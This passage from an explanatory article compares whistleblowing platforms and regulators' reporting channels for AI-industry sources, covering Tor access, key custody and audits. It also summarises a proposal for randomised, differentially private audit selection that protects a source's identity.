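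All recipients share one Hush Line service, so they need no hardware, and an employer that monitors the network can see that an employee visited Hush Line but not whether they wrote to a reporter, a lawyer or a school. However, an attacker has only one server to break into, and a court can send its order to Science & Design instead of the recipient. The organisation promises to resist demands to unmask sources but says it must comply with legitimate legal requests, so a source's protection ultimately depends on how little data it keeps.

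### Comparing the systems

The table compares the five systems using their operators' documentation. Cal OES represents American regulators because it has a web portal, while California's Attorney General takes calls. "Not documented" means the operator's main public description doesn't cover the point, so the system may be better or worse than the table indicates.

| | SecureDrop | GlobaLeaks | EU tool | Cal OES portal | Hush Line |
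|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onion service | Required | Optional | Not documented | Not documented | Assumed in the threat model |
| Who sees the network address | Nobody at the newsroom | The server, unless the source uses Tor | EQS and its host, unless the source uses Tor | The portal's host, unless the source uses Tor | The server, unless the source uses Tor |
| Where encryption for storage happens | Newsroom's server | Organisation's server | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented |
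| Who holds the keys | Newsroom | Recipients, and an administrator if escrow is on | The Commission, according to EQS | Not documented | Recipient with a PGP key; otherwise the operator |
| Open code | Yes | Yes | No | Not documented | Yes |
| Published audits | Yes, latest in 2026 | Yes, latest in 2026 | No full reports | Not documented | None cited in the threat model |
| Anonymous follow-up | Yes, with a codename | Yes, with a receipt | Yes, in a secure inbox | Not documented | Chat advertised |
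| Power to act on a report | Publication | Depends on the recipient | Information requests and fines | Can pass reports to the Attorney General, who can sue | Depends on the recipient |

The rows on network addresses and keys probably matter most to a source, because they show what somebody could obtain later. SecureDrop's documentation is the clearest on both points, and the Cal OES landing page covers neither.

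Open code and audits protect sources less directly, because neither covers how a particular organisation runs its server. A regulator using closed software could still protect a source better than a newsroom with an unpatched SecureDrop server, though the source would have no way to tell.

Being able to answer follow-up questions anonymously matters more to a regulator's source than to a newspaper's, because an official may have to close a case that lacks one essential fact, while a reporter can look for a second source. The EU tool's inbox is therefore a substantial advantage over a phone call to California when someone is reporting on a complicated safety test.

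The last row roughly reverses the pattern in the technical rows, because newsrooms lack a regulator's legal powers. The source's legal position also depends on who receives the disclosure. SB 53 protects disclosures to the Attorney General but does not explicitly protect disclosures to the public, so an employee who sends documents to a newspaper through SecureDrop gets better technical protection but weaker legal protection.

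### Whether regulators should match newsroom tools

SecureDrop alone would not meet a regulator's needs, because its recipients share one inbox and a regulator has to limit each file to the officials working on it. The regulator must also record who opened each file, meet deadlines and preserve evidence, and it may need to translate reports and redact names before consulting an expert. Some people would give up if they had to install Tor Browser to make a report. An ordinary form on a busy government website spares them that step and does not identify them as Tor users.

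Regulators also have reason to want names, because anonymity makes retaliation harder to prove. Software can solve part of that problem. A source who keeps a GlobaLeaks receipt can later log in and show that the report was theirs, if the report has not expired. But the receipt does not prove what the employer knew, and keeping it is a risk.

These arguments support good case management and an ordinary web form, but they don't count against adding an onion service. GlobaLeaks can run the form and the onion service on the same server, and public bodies such as ANAC have combined Tor access with formal case handling for years. Their experience shows that the combination is workable, but not how many sources choose Tor or whether those who do are safer. A regulator would also have to maintain the software. One that used GlobaLeaks last summer, for example, would have had to install fixes for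 29 vulnerabilities promptly.

The main argument for Tor is that it hides a source's network address from everyone who handles the report, so none of them can reveal it. A regulator's promise of confidentiality depends on too many people. California's officials can lawfully pass a report to several other parts of government. The AI Office relies on a vendor, which relies on a hosting company, and officials sometimes take jobs in the industry they supervise.

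Regulators should therefore probably offer an onion address next to the ordinary form and explain who can see what with each. They could keep their existing case-management software if its firewall let Tor users in. Requiring Tor would be harder to justify for a general channel, though it might be reasonable for a regulator that expected most of its reports from a few well-equipped AI developers. Even then, officials would know the contents of the report, and the server would handle readable text in every system whose operators document whether it does.

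### When an inspection points to the source

A regulator that never learns a source's name can still expose them by acting on the report. The official in the earlier example asked for a document by its title, but a more careful official could cause the same problem by opening an inspection a week after a dispute inside the company. Richter and Kusner (2026) point out in *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* that laws such as the EU directive protect the reporting channel but do not limit what a company can infer from the regulator's next steps.

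They propose choosing audit targets partly at random, so that a company can never be sure that a report triggered its audit. In their setting, an auditor makes *T* decisions in a row and each time picks one of *C* targets, which can be whole companies, teams or product lines. After an audit, earlier reports about that target no longer count. The adversary is the audited company, which sees every audit decision, knows exactly how the auditor chooses, and knows about every report except the one in question.

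Let R and R′ be two histories of reports that are identical except that one contains an extra report. M is the auditor's method, which turns a history into a sequence of audits. The method protects each report to level δ if, for every such pair and every set A of possible audit sequences,

Pr[M(R) ∈ A] ≤ Pr[M(R′) ∈ A] + δ.

One report can therefore change the probability of any outcome by at most δ. This is a form of differential privacy, a standard way to limit what published results reveal about one person's data. Richter and Kusner prove that if the company initially thinks there is a probability π that someone filed the report, seeing the audits improves its chance of guessing correctly by at most

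min(π, 1 − π) × δ,

which is never more than δ/2. With δ at 0.1, a company that starts at 50% can be right at most 55% of the time. If it starts with a 20% suspicion, it would be right 80% of the time by always guessing "no report", and the audits raise that to at most 82%.

An auditor who always picks the most-reported target gives a researcher who reports their employer almost no protection. If there are five developers and no reports, each has a 20% chance of an audit. The researcher's report then raises their employer's chance to 100%. Picking at random protects the researcher perfectly but misses the most-reported developer 80% of the time.

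The obvious compromise is randomised response, which economists have already proposed for whistleblowing. The auditor picks at random with probability *p* and otherwise picks the most-reported target. A lone report then raises its target's chance of an audit by

(1 − p) × (1 − 1/C),

and this must not exceed δ. With five developers and δ at 0.1, *p* has to be at least 87.5%. The auditor would still miss the most-reported developer at least 70% of the time, however many reports there were. Richter and Kusner prove the general result that randomised response can never beat random auditing by more than δ.

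Their own method adds random noise to a running count of reports about each target, then audits the target with the highest noisy count. A single report hardly affects the choice, but a large lead eventually outweighs the noise. The noise grows slowly with the number of decisions. With δ at 0.1, its basic scale is 6.3 reports for 100 decisions and 7.2 for 1,000. Halving δ to 0.05 roughly doubles the scale.

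Richter and Kusner tested the method in simulations. In one, they gave a single target a lead of 0 to 128 reports and ran 1,000 trials for each setting. The method's error rate fell quickly as the lead grew, while randomised response barely improved. In another, 50 targets received reports over 1,000 decisions, averaging one report per decision about the leading target and 0.2 about each of the others. The noisy method stayed close to an auditor who ignored privacy, while randomised response left far more reports waiting.

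That second simulation involves about 10,800 reports, but an AI regulator may receive only a few each month. After 100 decisions without an audit, the accumulated noise on each count has a standard deviation of about ten reports when δ is 0.1. With five developers, a lead of 32 reports would keep the error rate below about 5%, but a lead of one or two would be indistinguishable from the noise. The method also counts a vague complaint and a detailed account of a failed safety test as one report each.

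A better algorithm cannot remove this conflict. If δ is 0.1, a single report can raise the chance of an audit by at most ten percentage points under any method. An official with convincing evidence of imminent danger should not leave the decision to audit to chance. The guarantee may suit routine oversight, but urgent cases need an exception, and sources should know about it before they report.

The protection also weakens with each report a person files. Three reports could give the company an advantage of up to 15 percentage points instead of 5. Because the bound is an average over possible audit sequences, an unlucky sequence could make the company much surer than the average suggests. Richter and Kusner had no data from a real regulator, and they assume the auditor keeps the reports secret. They warn that their guarantee does not cover leaked access logs or audits with too narrow a scope.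 If the auditor chose a developer at random but then asked only about the researcher's test, the random choice would not protect the researcher.

Scheduled audits are a simpler way to protect a source. From 2028, large developers in Illinois will face an audit every year whether or not anyone has complained, so an audit won't suggest that someone has. The state could ask auditors to examine all recent safety tests, including the one in the researcher's report. But a researcher who reported just after one audit might wait almost a year for the next, long after the developer had released the model.
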